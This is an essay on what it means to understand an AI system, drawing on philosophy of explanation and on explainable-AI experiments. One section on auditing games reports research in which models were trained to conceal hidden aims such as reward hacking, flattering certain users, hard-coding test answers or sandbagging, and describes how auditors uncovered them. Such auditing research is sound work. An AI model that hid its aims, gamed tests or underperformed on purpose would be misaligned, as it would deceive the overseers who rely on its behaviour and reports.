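Daniel Wilkenfeld proposed in 2013 that a person understands a thing when they have a certain kind of mental representation of it, meaning a structure in the mind that has content and that thinking can transform. In situations relevant to the context, the person must be able to alter this structure slightly so that the new version supports good inferences about the thing or successful ways of handling it. Wilkenfeld wanted his account of objectual understanding to include people such as a good mechanic who has no theory of engines.

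Suppose a researcher thinks a single feature causes the chatbot's refusals, then finds a refusal in which that feature was inactive. If the researcher can add a second cause to the explanation and use the revised version to predict the next refusal, they understand something about the chatbot. Someone who had only memorised "the explosives feature causes refusals" would not know how to use the new finding.

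On Wilkenfeld's account, how much a person must be able to do to count as understanding something depends on the context. A student may count as understanding history in an introductory class but not before a panel of experts. J. Adam Carter argues that it is better to credit the student with a lower degree of understanding in the harder setting than with none. This seems right, since the student knows the same history in both settings.

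Another worry is that someone could skilfully manipulate a set of beliefs that is consistent but false. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests also requiring that the central beliefs be true.

Christoph Kelp raises the more fundamental objection that an all-knowing being would surely understand everything but might never draw an inference or make a prediction, since it would already know every answer. Wilkenfeld could reply that the being has the ability to manipulate its representations but never needs to use it. If Kelp insists that the being lacks even the ability, it is much less obvious that the being understands anything. It would be like an engineer who has a list of every fact about a network but cannot infer one from another.

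Smith (2014), in *Explanation, understanding, and control*, connects representations more directly to action. On this account, to understand why something is so, a person must have a representation of a successful explanation and be able to use it to form rational intentions under a wide range of conditions. For an engineer, this would include deciding which component to change when a model misbehaves in a way nobody has seen before.

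### Success in using the system

Wilkenfeld's account is hard to test because nobody can observe a mental representation. Researchers in explainable AI, the field that tries to make AI systems understandable to people, want something they can observe.

Researchers in explainable AI usually describe what they produce as explanations. Páez, in *The Pragmatic Turn in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, argues that they should aim at understanding instead. Philosophers normally require an explanation to be true, and Páez thinks that nobody has access to the truth about what happens inside an opaque network. An explanation that satisfies the people who built a network may also be useless to the doctors and parole officers who use it, since they are not going to become computer scientists. Páez also argues that people's trust in a system depends partly on their goals and on how much risk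 they will accept, so a clear explanation and a good record of predictions are not enough to make them trust it.

The claim about truth is the weakest part of this argument. Páez, in *Axe the X in XAI*, says that nobody can verify the weights in the hidden layers, because many different settings would produce equally accurate models. But an engineer with access to the network can read its weights, and the existence of other good settings does not change them. Páez makes a stronger point in saying that it is unclear how to interpret the weights in terms of the original inputs, even when all of them are visible.

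Páez's positive proposal, that understanding is a "success concept", survives this objection. On this view, a person shows understanding by successfully using what they know. Páez takes this partly from Jaakko Kuorikoski and Petri Ylikoski, who hold that a person who understands something can say what would have happened if things had been different, what would happen if certain things changed, and how to bring about a desired result. Páez adds that people can also show understanding by fixing or improving a system, profiting from it or gaming it. For example, a job applicant who learns how to get a high rank from an untrustworthy hiring system has understood something about it. Páez thinks simplified surrogate models are the best tools for this kind of success.

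This account has no single benchmark for understanding, because different people want to do different things with a system. That is sensible, but the claim that a method makes a network understandable is then incomplete until someone adds for whom and for what purpose.

### Six abilities and a hiring system

Speith, Crook and colleagues (2024), in *Conceptualizing understanding in explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)*, try to fill in these details. They draw on philosophy, psychology, education and computer science to sort the abilities relevant to understanding AI systems into six clusters. They illustrate these abilities with a hiring system that ranks applicants using their CVs and test results. A hiring manager uses the ranking to decide whom to interview. April is one of the applicants.

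| Ability | What it involves | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Recognising | Seeing what a piece of information means | The manager sees that April ranks tenth |
| Assessing | Judging when something about the system is inadequate | April judges whether her rejection was fair |
| Predicting | Anticipating roughly what the system will do | A careers consultant expects the system to rank April highly and encourages her to apply |
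| Intervening | Changing the input or the system to achieve a goal | April adds information that she knows will count in her favour |
| Explaining | Giving the causes of an output or describing how the parts produce it | The manager tells April why she was unsuccessful |
| Designing | Specifying the parts, their organisation and how they work together | A developer works out a fair and accurate system from scratch |

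If April suspects discrimination, she needs to assess a single decision by finding out whether a protected attribute, such as her sex, influenced it. A method that shows which parts of her application counted against her could help. If the reasons are not obviously good or bad, she may also need the manager to explain why the company considers them relevant. To do better in the next round, she needs to intervene on her own application, so it would help to know what change would have got her an interview.

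Sam is an external auditor who checks whether the system is fair to different groups overall. He has to assess the statistics of its behaviour and predict whether it will go on behaving this way. He could not do this just by knowing why April was rejected, and she could not learn why from his statistics, because a system can treat women fairly on average and still reject one of them for a bad reason.

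Speith and colleagues distinguish finding out whether a system is fair from making it fair. If Sam finds that the system is unfair, a developer has to change its internal processing to fix this. Sam might be able to predict exactly which applicants the system will treat badly without knowing which part to change, so an explanation that is good enough for Sam may be of little use to the developer.

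Speith and colleagues arrange the abilities in a pyramid, with recognising at the bottom, designing at the top, and intervening and explaining on the same level. The order is only a rough guide to difficulty. An engineer who does not know what the job requires may be able to explain how the system produced a ranking but not to assess the ranking. Researchers should not always aim for the top of the pyramid, since April does not need to be able to design a hiring system.

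Training a deep neural network does not count as designing it, because the people who train it do not specify how it works. By this standard, the developers of a large language model lack the most demanding ability for their own model. Speith and colleagues mention one attempt to reverse-engineer a deep network well enough to rebuild it by setting the connection weights by hand. They also note that a complete diagram of a system's parts and their interactions is in effect a design for it.

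At the bottom of the pyramid, "understanding the system" is less clearly the right description. A manager who knows that "10" means tenth place can read the output but may know nothing else about the system. Speith and colleagues call this a limited understanding, but it seems closer to understanding what the label means.

The philosopher Krishnan objects more generally that these abilities are more plausibly a result of interpretability than what interpretability consists in. Krishnan would rather have researchers aim directly at fairness and similar goals than try to define understanding. Speith and colleagues answer that they want a useful way of specifying understanding, not a definition of its nature. The same few abilities are relevant to many goals, so they are worth naming. Speith and colleagues accept that someone might understand a system but be unable to talk about it or act on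 that understanding. In practice, though, an auditor who could not report a problem would be little help to April. Researchers have measured several of these abilities in experiments, but designing is usually too difficult to test.

### Predicting with a lookup table

Suppose a clerk has a table that pairs thousands of prompts with a chatbot's responses. When asked how the chatbot will respond to one of these prompts, the clerk looks up the answer and is always right. Or suppose the clerk has another neural network that accurately forecasts what the chatbot will do. In both cases the clerk predicts very well but seems to understand nothing about the chatbot.

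Speith and colleagues doubt that people who parrot an explanation or predict an output by luck are explaining or predicting at all. They suggest that researchers can detect this by asking people to rephrase the explanation or make predictions about a range of counterfactual cases. However, the clerk is not guessing, and a method that is right every time is a good basis for prediction.

One reply is to require that understanding extend to new cases. The clerk with the table fails when asked about an unlisted prompt, and nobody could list every prompt. If a chatbot has a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens (words and pieces of words), there are about 10⁴⁷ possible ten-token prompts. Anyone who can predict the responses to arbitrary new prompts must therefore be using something much more compact than a table. Wilkenfeld later developed this idea into an account of understanding as compression.

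But the requirement excludes the table only because the table would be too big. If a small network had a few hundred possible inputs, a complete table would pass every test on new inputs, and its owner would understand no more than before. The forecasting network is a problem at any size, because it can handle new prompts. So someone who gives this reply must concede that good prediction, even on new cases, is not enough for understanding.

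Another reply is to ask counterfactual questions of the kind James Woodward made central to the theory of explanation. For example, what would the chatbot have said if the feature for explosives had been inactive? The clerk's table has no entry for this. A forecasting network trained only on prompts and responses probably could not answer it either, though engineers could train another network on the results of interventions. The reply is good, but it gives special status to questions about what the output depends on. That is already a partial theory of what understanding is about, which a list of abilities does not provide.

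Testing the clerk without outside aid would also help. Without the forecasting network, however good it is, the clerk can only guess. Applied strictly, though, this test would rule out most scientific understanding, since researchers rely on diagrams, notebooks and computers to think about anything complicated. A fairer test would allow aids that support a person's reasoning and exclude aids that replace it. A researcher with a circuit diagram still has to work out what would follow from a change, whereas the clerk just reads out the answer. Many cases will fall in between, particularly when a researcher works with an AI system.

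A clerk with a good enough memory to learn the whole table would pass even the strict test. Ylikoski holds that an ability can have any inner basis as long as the performance is correct, so he would presumably have to say that this clerk has some understanding of what the table covers. Anyone who rejects that conclusion must accept that understanding also depends on how a person arrives at the answer.

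### Steering without knowing why

Suppose a technician discovers by trial and error that raising one internal value makes a chatbot more polite. The technician is then able to intervene whenever a customer asks for more politeness, but does not know why the intervention works. Doctors were in a similar position with aspirin, which they prescribed for decades before anyone knew how it reduced pain and fever.

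Páez makes the same kind of criticism of methods that identify which change to an input would have produced a different output. Such a method "tells you how to change the output, but not why the output changes". This is a difficulty for an account that measures understanding by success in using a system, since a person who follows the advice may succeed without knowing why the output changes. But Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell recommend such explanations as a way to help people act rather than merely understand.

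The technician does understand that this value affects the chatbot's politeness, but Khalifa would call this minimal understanding. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a comparison from the debate about the value of understanding. A person who sorts chicks by sex may know which are female without being able to say how they can tell, but it is much less plausible that someone could understand the American Civil War without being able to explain how any of it fitted together. The technician seems more like the chick sorter, although Grimm thinks some understanding can be inarticulate.

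The same three requirements help show what the technician lacks. To test transfer, one could ask whether raising the value would also work in French, or on a conversation that was already polite. Counterfactual questions could include what would happen if the value were twice as high, or if another feature were switched off at the same time. The technician should have to answer before running the experiment, because otherwise the answers come from the network.

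It would be hard to deny that a technician who could do all this, unlike the one who found a single useful setting, understood something about how the chatbot produces polite answers, even if they could not put it into words. Success at one task therefore proves little, and the replies rescue the ability account only if understanding is judged by success across many tasks, including some that the person has not practised.

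Even a wide range of successes might not be enough for understanding if they were unrelated. With the clerk's table, the technician could both predict the chatbot's responses and make it more polite. But if the chatbot started insulting people despite the higher setting, the table would not help the technician find out what had gone wrong. A researcher who knew what the setting acted on, and what else could affect politeness, would at least know where to look for the cause.

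## Experiments that test whether people understand a model

If people show their understanding of a model by what they can do with it, researchers can measure that understanding. In the usual experiment, participants study some of a model's inputs and outputs, and one group also gets explanations of those outputs. Everyone then predicts the model's outputs for new inputs. If the group with explanations predicts better than a control group that studied the same examples without explanations, the explanations presumably taught people something about the model.

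Simulatability is how well a person can predict a model's outputs on new inputs. Hase and Bansal (2020) test this in two ways in *Evaluating Explainable AI*. In forward simulation, participants get a new input and predict the model's output. In counterfactual simulation, they see an input and the model's output, then predict the output for an altered version of that input. Counterfactual simulation resembles the w-questions that Barman and colleagues want in their benchmark.

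In other experiments, people diagnose or repair a model. Speith and colleagues mention that the inventors of the surrogate method LIME asked participants to find out why a classifier was failing and then improve it. Piltaver and colleagues asked people which values they would have to change to alter a decision tree's answer.

### A model that anyone can read

In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, one of the founding studies, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) asked Americans recruited online to estimate the prices of New York flats. One group had no model to help them. The rest had help from a linear equation, simple enough to read in full, that added a fixed amount for each feature of a flat, such as $350,000 for every bathroom. Some of these participants saw the equation and others saw only its results. The equation used either two features or eight,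 but both versions gave the same rounded prediction for almost every flat.

In the first experiment, 1,250 people practised on ten flats and then worked through twelve new ones. For each new flat, they guessed the model's prediction, saw the actual prediction and then gave their own estimate of the price. People who saw the two-feature equation guessed the model's predictions best. Those who saw the eight-feature equation did worst, even though it showed them the model's whole mechanism.

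The last two flats had more bathrooms than bedrooms, so the model overpriced them. One had a single bedroom and three bathrooms. People who could see the equation stayed closer to the model's inflated price for this flat than people who could not. A second experiment, with 750 new participants and lower prices, gave the same result.

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspect that the numbers overwhelmed people, who then failed to notice how odd the flat was. Two further experiments support this. When 1,000 people made their own estimates before seeing the model, those who saw the equation were no worse at correcting its mistakes. In the last experiment, with 800 people, those who saw the equation were again worse at this, except when they read a warning that the flat was unusual.

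Participants who saw the two-feature equation had a good idea of what the model would predict, so their worse price estimates do not show that they understood the model less. Those who did not see it apparently assumed, wrongly, that the model would allow for the strange layout, and this mistake may have helped them estimate the price better. Noticing that a price is absurd takes some knowledge of flats as well as of the model. Speith and colleagues argue that predicting a model and assessing it are separate abilities, and here showing people the equation improved their predictions but made them worse at assessing the model.

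### Explanations of networks

A network is much harder to read than a linear equation, so experiments on networks usually test partial explanations. Hase and Bansal recruited 32 undergraduates who had taken at least one course in computer science or statistics. One network judged whether film reviews were positive, and another judged whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. The students tried five kinds of explanation:

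- LIME, which gives a weight to each of the most important words or facts
- Anchor, which gives a rule under which the output will very probably stay the same
- Decision Boundary, which shows a series of small changes that ends with a different output
- Prototype, which shows the most similar example the network has learned from
- Composite, which combines the other four

The students made one round of predictions without explanations and another with them. Hase and Bansal chose examples on which the network was wrong half the time, so nobody could succeed just by giving the true answer. They collected 2,166 responses over 39 tests.

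Before seeing explanations, students predicted about 63% of the outputs correctly for reviews and 71% for incomes. LIME raised accuracy on incomes by about 11 percentage points, and Prototype raised accuracy on counterfactual tests by nearly 10. No other method, including the composite, clearly helped. The LIME and Prototype results are a little uncertain because Hase and Bansal made twenty comparisons, and about one in twenty would pass the usual significance test by chance even if no method worked. The margins of error were also wide enough that some of the other methods may work.

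An explanation can be correct about the original case and still leave people unable to predict what would happen in a slightly different one. In one example, the network had judged a review positive, and Anchor gave the presence of the word "bittersweet" as the condition for this. The students then had to predict the output for an altered review, in which "teary" replaced "bittersweet" and a few other things changed. Anchor's rule didn't help, because it covers only reviews that contain "bittersweet". The network switched to "negative", and students who had seen various kinds of explanation predicted this in only 7 of 13 responses.

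*What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (Colin, Fel and colleagues, 2021) criticises tests in which the same people always see examples first without explanations and then with them, because practice alone could improve their scores. Hase and Bansal's test uses this order. Colin and colleagues therefore put each participant in only one condition. They also added a control group that saw heatmaps unrelated to the network, in case any picture made people pay more attention. This group predicted about as well as people who saw no heatmap, so the unrelated heatmaps did not seem to have this effect.

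The real explanations were also heatmaps, which highlight the parts of an image that mattered most to the network's answer. Colin and colleagues tested six methods of making them, with 1,150 participants recruited online. In each of three sessions, a participant studied five images with the network's answers and then predicted its answers for seven new images, this time without heatmaps. There were three tasks:

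| Task | What participants had to work out | Final accuracy without heatmaps | Final accuracy with the best method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huskies and wolves | The network was using the background, such as snow | 63% | 84% |
| Leaves of two plant families | The network was using details that non-experts overlook | 79% | 86% |
| Kit foxes and red foxes | Why the network often confused them | 59% | No method reliably better |

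Heatmaps probably failed with foxes because they show which parts of an image the network responds to, but not which features of those parts. If a heatmap highlights the ears, a participant still doesn't know whether the network responds to their shape or their size. Heatmaps helped less when the highlighted parts of the two kinds of animal looked alike.

Colin and colleagues also compared their results with a standard measure of faithfulness, the drop in the network's score after removing the pixels that a method highlights most. Some of the methods that did best on this measure were among the least useful to people. With only six methods and three tasks, the evidence for any correlation is weak, but the result fits the case of the engineer who knows all the weights.

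The study's title implies that prediction is necessary for understanding, which is plausible. The experiment also treats successful prediction as sufficient. A participant who has worked out that the network answers "wolf" when an image contains snow will do very well on the first task and does understand something about why the network gives its answers, but may know nothing about how it detects snow.

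### When language models explain themselves

When asked why it gave an answer, a language model will produce fluent reasons whether or not they match what happened inside it. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) tested whether such reasons still help people predict a model's answers. Their 28 volunteers saw GPT-4's answer to a yes/no question and predicted its answer to a related question, first without the model's explanation and then with it.

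Accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, and confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. Hong and Roth conclude that the explanations helped people predict the model. But the study was small, so such a small gain in accuracy could easily be noise, while the increase in confidence is much less likely to be.

The participants' notes suggest what went wrong. Explanations helped when they contained a criterion that also applied to the new question. In other cases, a vivid but irrelevant detail misled people. One participant read an explanation that compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, and inferred that the model would call police officers' work dangerous. Hong and Roth give this as an example of an explanation that is persuasive but not diagnostic.

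The choice of new questions also made a large difference. Without explanations, people were right 82% of the time when the new question only changed a word like "all" to "some", but 36% of the time, worse than chance, when it reversed an assumption behind the original. An experimenter could therefore make people appear to understand GPT-4 by choosing only the first kind of question. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) describes a 2025 study of longer answers, which found that explanations improved people's predictions of a model more on tasks that require skill than on those that require knowledge.

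Because experiments with people are slow and expensive, many researchers now use a second language model as the participant. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) trains a model with the same architecture as the original to predict the original's outputs, with and without explanations, and uses the difference in accuracy to estimate how useful the explanations would be to people. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) reports a test of this kind in which the information in an explanation mattered more than its fluency. The most useful explanations simply quoted the sentence that had most influenced the model's answer.

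These tests can probably show whether an explanation contains useful information, but not whether a person could use it. In Hong and Roth's study, a language model acting as judge made the same yes/no prediction as the human participants only about 60% of the time. The judges also gained far more from explanations than people did, about 30 percentage points for a weaker judge and 15 for a stronger one, though on a larger set of questions. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* warns that such simulators can bypass the explanations. A simulator that would answer the question the same way as the original model can predict that model's answer without learning anything from an explanation.

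### Feeling sure

Hong and Roth's participants became much more confident but hardly more accurate. Rozenblit and Keil's 2002 experiments on everyday devices would lead one to expect this. They called the effect the illusion of explanatory depth. *Irresponsible Counselors* (2026) describes a similar result that Chromik and colleagues found for AI. Users who had seen explanations of a model's decisions felt that they understood it, but did badly at predicting its decisions in new cases.

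Hase and Bansal found no sign that people can tell which explanations are helping them. Their students rated each explanation from 1 to 7 for how well it showed why the network had given its answer. The composite was among the best rated, but it did not clearly improve the students' predictions. For film reviews, a rise in rating from 4 to 5 was associated with a change in accuracy between a loss of 3 percentage points and a gain of 5. This does not rule out a modest link, but a company that only asks its users whether an explanation is clear will learn very little about whether it helps them.

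*Principles of Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (2021) suggests that giving people more explanation may only make a system seem more trustworthy. It also cites education research showing that people learn by explaining things to themselves or to others. Similarly, Rozenblit and Keil's participants discovered how little they knew by trying to give an explanation. An interpretability researcher could do something similar by writing down what they expect an intervention to do before running it.

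Messeri and Crockett warned in 2024 that scientists who rely on AI can also have illusions of understanding, and Zhu and colleagues repeat the warning. For example, members of a laboratory that uses a network to predict the shapes of proteins very accurately might come to feel that they understand how proteins fold, when they only have a reliable source of predictions. Zhu and colleagues also cite research on learning that distinguishes immediate performance from what people retain. A test given minutes after the explanation cannot detect this difference.

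### Searching a model for a planted aim

Auditing games are a harder test than predicting the next answer. One group of researchers trains a model to have a hidden aim or habit, and other people try to discover it. In the best-known game, run in 2025, Marks and colleagues trained a language model to aim at reward hacking, which means getting high scores by exploiting flaws in the scoring instead of doing the task well, and to conceal this aim. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams found it.

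Researchers can find a model's hidden aim from its behaviour alone, without any knowledge of its internal workings. One technique that Marks and colleagues introduced is to make the model write the user's next message instead of its own, since that message may contain information the model would withhold from an answer.

Comparing such methods properly requires repeating the search many times. Human teams cannot do this because they know the answer after the first game, so Sheshadri and colleagues used an AI agent as the auditor. They built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or subtly favouring Russia's interests. The agent could always chat with the model, and in most conditions it also had one extra tool. It made ten guesses at the end of each attempt and succeeded if any was right.

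With chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of attempts. The best tool raised this to 58%. It used a second language model to write many varied pieces of text, which the audited model continued. Tools that examined the model's internals helped less. On the easiest group of models, they raised the average success rate from 40% to 47%, while the text-continuation tool raised it to 87%. One internal method, which steered the model towards honesty, made the agent perform worse, partly because the model's output then included admissions of faults it did not have, and the agent pursued these false leads.

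Internal evidence did help in some cases. One model expressed scepticism about AI regulation, but only when discussing specific laws. The agent discovered this in 1 of 16 attempts by chatting with the model. It succeeded in 8 of 16 with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a network's activity down into features, because it used features about regulation and criticism of government to choose its questions. But two of the tools that only prompted the model did better, succeeding in 15 of 16 attempts each.

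In another case the agent had the right feature but could not use it. The model cheated on impossible programming problems by hard-coding the answers to the tests. The sparse autoencoder gave the agent a good clue, a feature for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but the agent kept asking general questions about code. Sheshadri and colleagues observe that it is easier to check a hypothesis than to come up with the right one. The agent was much like the auditor who knows that a feature for explosives caused a refusal but cannot say what follows from it.

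On this evidence, success mostly did not depend on understanding a model's internal workings, but this may not generalise. A more capable agent, or a person with experience of reading features, might get more out of the internal tools. The text-continuation tool also worked best on models that had learned their behaviour from documents describing it, probably because such models tend to reproduce similar documents when they continue a text. A model that acquired an aim by accident in training would have no such documents to reproduce. Behavioural evidence can also fail badly. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) report that a human team trying to tell which of five models were hiding their abilities classified only one correctly at first, and two after getting permission to train the models.

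One of the models gave only positive feedback to people who said they worked at Anthropic. The agent suspected this and confirmed it by comparing how the model treated users from different AI companies. An auditor who knows this can explain why a particular researcher received praise, and can say that someone from another company would not have. This is understanding-why by most of the standards considered so far. It came entirely from changing the inputs, though, and a developer could not tell from it which part of the network to change.

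### What a good score leaves open

Scoring well on these tests might be all there is to understanding, or it might only be evidence of it. *Machine understanding* (Chen, Grimm and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the difference with two systems that predict how far an object falls in a given time. One looks up the answer in a table of observations and is right 83% of the time. The other uses Newton's equation, ignores air resistance and is right 76% of the time. If scoring well is all there is to understanding, the system with the table understands falling objects better. If the score is only evidence, one can still say that the equation, unlike the table, captures how distance depends on time.

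A participant in an experiment could also do well from memory, like the clerk with the table of prompts, particularly if the new inputs resemble the old ones. Counterfactual tests make this less likely, but the experimenter still has to choose which changes to ask about.

A good score on sampled inputs is also weak evidence of how well people can predict the model on rare ones. If Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues had tested only ordinary flats, they would have found that the two-feature equation helped people predict the model, and they would have seen no sign of a drawback. They knew which unusual flats to add because they could see from the equation that it put far too high a price on an extra bathroom. They note that such cases would have been harder to find with a black box.

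## Understanding as a grasp of what depends on what

Newton's equation, unlike the table, captures what depends on what, and many philosophers think this is what matters for understanding. On their view, we understand a thing by grasping its dependence relations, in which one thing is as it is because of another.

Jaegwon Kim contrasted two ideas of what a person grasps when they understand something. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates them with a rusting metal bar. On Hempel's deductive model, the person grasps the logical link between a sentence about the rust and sentences about the damp air, the metal and a general law, all of which the person believes. Kim, Grimm and Greco think the person grasps the actual connection between damp and rust, which would exist even if nobody had beliefs about it. Grimm (2014), in *Understanding as knowledge of causes*, uses this idea to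 defend the traditional view that understanding is knowledge of causes. He thinks the objections to that view show only that we understand the actual causal relationships in the world, not a set of statements about them.

Grimm compares grasping such relationships to having a "mobile" map. In a diagram of a chatbot's refusal, for example, arrows might run from the words of a prompt to the feature for explosives, and from there to the refusal. Someone who has memorised the diagram can redraw it, but grasping it also means being able to work out what would happen to the refusal if the feature became weaker.

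### Dellsén's definition

Dellsén's *Beyond Explanation* uses this idea to define objectual understanding. A person understands a phenomenon if and only if they grasp a sufficiently accurate and comprehensive model of the dependence relations of the phenomenon or its contextually relevant parts. They understand it in proportion to how accurate and comprehensive the model is.

A model can be any structure of information with a key showing which of its parts represent which parts of the phenomenon. It can record both what depends on what and what does not. These dependences need not be causal. In an example of Kim's, Xanthippe became a widow because Socrates died, but his death did not cause her widowhood in the way that the hemlock caused his death. Similarly, a feature spread across many units depends on their activity but isn't caused by it, because the feature is just a pattern in that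 activity.

A model is less accurate when it gets a dependence relation wrong, and less comprehensive when it leaves one out. Suppose one researcher has a correct diagram of five components behind the chatbot's refusals, and another has a diagram of fifty components with a few arrows in the wrong place. The larger diagram gives up some accuracy to cover more, which Dellsén counts as a kind of idealisation, while the smaller one gives up coverage to avoid mistakes, which he calls abstraction. Either can improve understanding if the gain outweighs the loss, though Dellsén gives no formula for weighing them. Context determines how good the model has to be before we say that someone understands, and which parts of the phenomenon it has to cover. A physician and an ecologist, for example, need quite different models of human mating.

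A full list of a network's weights, together with the rules of calculation, is a perfectly accurate and comprehensive model of what depends on what at the lowest level. If having the list counted as grasping it, the engineer who could not say why the chatbot refused would understand the network perfectly. Dellsén's definition does not settle whether it counts, because he uses "grasp" only as a placeholder for whatever relation connects a mind to a model. Grimm's mobile map handles the case better. It implies that having the list is not enough, because nobody can change one weight among billions in their head and follow the consequences.

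### Understanding what one cannot explain

Most philosophers who write about scientific understanding think that understanding a phenomenon requires an explanation of it, or at least of some of its features. Dellsén describes three kinds of case in which it does not.

Some facts may have no explanation. Kvanvig imagines an electron that has an equal chance of going left or right, with nothing to determine which. Someone who knows this understands the system better than someone still looking for a hidden cause, although neither can explain why the electron went left. Khalifa replies that the probabilities do explain it. Dellsén disagrees, but also offers an example that does not involve chance. The fine-structure constant, roughly 1/137, describes the strength of electromagnetic forces. Physicists can measure it, but no accepted theory explains why it has that value. If nothing explains it,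 discovering this would improve our understanding of electromagnetism.

Many chatbots, for example, choose each word partly at random from those with the highest scores. If two words have the same score, nothing inside the network explains why one appeared and not the other, and an auditor who knows this won't waste time looking for a reason there.

A model can also improve our understanding of one thing by explaining another. In Niels Bohr's model of the atom, electrons can only occupy orbits of certain sizes, each with its own energy. An electron that jumps between orbits therefore gains or loses a fixed amount of energy, which explains why hydrogen gives off light only at certain wavelengths. The model does not explain why the orbits have those sizes, yet a chemistry textbook that Dellsén quotes credits Bohr with helping us to understand the atom. Similarly, researchers who find a feature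 for explosives that explains the refusals understand the network better than they did, even though nothing they have found explains the feature.

The remaining cases involve learning that two things are unconnected. Galileo considered what would happen if heavier objects fell faster than lighter ones. A light stone tied to a heavy one should then slow it down, but the two together weigh more than the heavy stone alone, so they should also fall faster. Since they cannot do both, gravitational acceleration does not depend on mass. Dellsén adds the example of the sun and the moon, which look almost the same size. This is a coincidence, though people once suspected a connection. The sun is about 400 times wider than the moon and about 400 times further away.

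Khalifa thinks that Galileo's argument gives us only "proto-understanding", because it rules out some potential explanations of acceleration without supplying one. Dellsén counts it as a small amount of real understanding. They may both be right, since Khalifa means understanding why objects accelerate as they do, and Dellsén means understanding acceleration as a whole. The distinction is useful in interpretability, where many experiments find no effect. A researcher who switches off a feature for violence and sees no change in the chatbot's refusals is no closer to explaining why it refuses, but understands the chatbot as a whole better.

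### What a diagram of arrows leaves out

Linnemann and Michels (2026), in *Scientific understanding as dependency-grasping*, accept the central idea but argue that Dellsén's definition does not properly separate a scientist's understanding from a layperson's. Their main example is a pair of equations for a population of hares (x) and the lynxes that eat them (y):

dx/dt = αx − βxy

dy/dt = δxy − γy

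The left-hand sides are the rates at which the two populations change. Hares multiply at a natural rate α and die from predation at a rate set by β. Lynxes multiply according to how many hares they eat, at a rate set by δ, and die at a natural rate γ.

A simple dependency model of the same animals would have arrows from natural growth and predation to the change in hares, and from hares eaten and natural deaths to the change in lynxes. It includes every relevant factor and all its arrows are correct, so it is as good as it can be by Dellsén's two measures. But someone who grasped only the arrows would not know that the populations cycle, with a rise in hares always followed by a rise in lynxes. Many circuit diagrams have the same limitation. An arrow from one component to another shows that the first affects the second, but not whether it raises or lowers the second's activity, or by how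 much.

Linnemann and Michels therefore add another measure of quality, "scientific model embeddedness", which is how closely a dependency model matches the established scientific models of its subject. A coarse model will always give less scientific understanding than one that preserves everything important in the equations. They still think coarse models are a valuable addition, because a bare pattern of arrows can help someone recognise the same structure in another subject.

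This works well for lynxes and hares but less well for neural networks, because there is no established scientific model of a large language model to match. If the weights were the standard, the engineer's list would again score perfectly. If the standard were the best available circuit diagram, a match would be only as good as the diagram. Still, the example shows that a dependency model should include how strongly and in what way one thing depends on another, and including this does not require an established model.

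Their other objection is that scientists also know the limits of their models. A physicist who treats a basketball as a point with no spin knows that this is good enough for choosing the angle of a shot but not for giving advice about backspin. Someone who counts the fish in a lake with a net knows that the count misses fish small enough to slip through the mesh. Neither fact is a dependence relation within the thing under study, so a model of those relations cannot include it. Linnemann and Michels propose attaching such information to the dependency model. This would improve the model's quality, and it would also mean that no dependency model could give genuine scientific understanding of a situation to which the original scientific model does not apply.

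Dellsén distinguishes understanding a model from understanding the thing it represents, and one could argue that knowing a model's limits belongs only to the first. In practice the two are difficult to separate, because a researcher who applies a circuit diagram to prompts it does not cover will make false predictions about the network.

### What would have happened otherwise

Linnemann and Michels capture the details that arrows leave out by borrowing from James Woodward's interventionism, now a dominant theory of scientific explanation. It holds that X explains Y if changing X would change Y in some predictable way. By this test, a drop in air pressure explains a storm but a barometer doesn't, because pushing its needle down by hand would not make it rain.

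An explanation is better the more questions it answers about what would have happened if things had been different. Kuorikoski and Ylikoski similarly judge a person's understanding by how many such questions the person can answer correctly and how precisely. Christopher Hitchcock and Woodward add that an explanation is deeper if the relation it describes holds under a wider range of changes. For example, the discovery that raising one internal value makes a chatbot more polite would provide a deeper explanation if it held for large increases as well as small ones.

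In *Scientific Understanding as Narrative Intelligibility*, Siegel accepts Woodward's theory of explanation but denies that explaining something is enough to understand it. In an example from the philosopher David Lewis, Lewis writes a reference for a candidate, who gets the job, meets a partner there and eventually has grandchildren. The grandchildren would not have existed without the letter, so "Lewis's letter caused the grandchildren to exist" counts as an explanation under Woodward's theory, but it baffles anyone who has not heard the story.

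Adding more causes does not necessarily improve understanding. One could say that Lewis admired the candidate's dissertation, that the letter went by post and that somebody on the hiring committee respected Lewis. Siegel claims that this explanation answers as many questions about what would have happened otherwise as one that mentions the job, the partner and the children, but only the second makes sense of the outcome. Siegel concludes that understanding also requires seeing how each event bears on the result, as one does when following a narrative.

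An interventionist could answer that it matters which questions an explanation answers, not only how many. The version about the post leaves out what would have happened if the candidate had never met the partner, which is the part that puzzles people. Either way, the example warns of a similar problem in interpretability. "This feature caused the refusal" may be true but unhelpful in the same way as the sentence about the letter, and listing twenty more causes may not supply what is missing.

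### Swapping activity between two runs

With a neural network, researchers can make the changes considered in Woodward's test instead of only imagining them. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Abstraction*, start from Woodward's kind of causal explanation and point out that researchers can measure and alter every small part of a network exactly, which they cannot do with a brain or an economy. But the engineer's case suggests that knowing all the low-level causal facts is not enough for understanding, so Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues look for a simpler description that is still faithful to how the network works.

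The most widely used experiment is activation patching. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, describe the procedure roughly as follows:

1. Choose two prompts that differ in one important respect, such as "The Louvre is in" and "The Colosseum is in".
2. Choose which internal activity to replace, for example the output of one layer.
3. Run the network on the Louvre prompt and save that activity.
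4. Run the network on the Colosseum prompt, but overwrite the chosen activity with the saved version.
5. See how the scores for "Paris" and "Rome" have changed.
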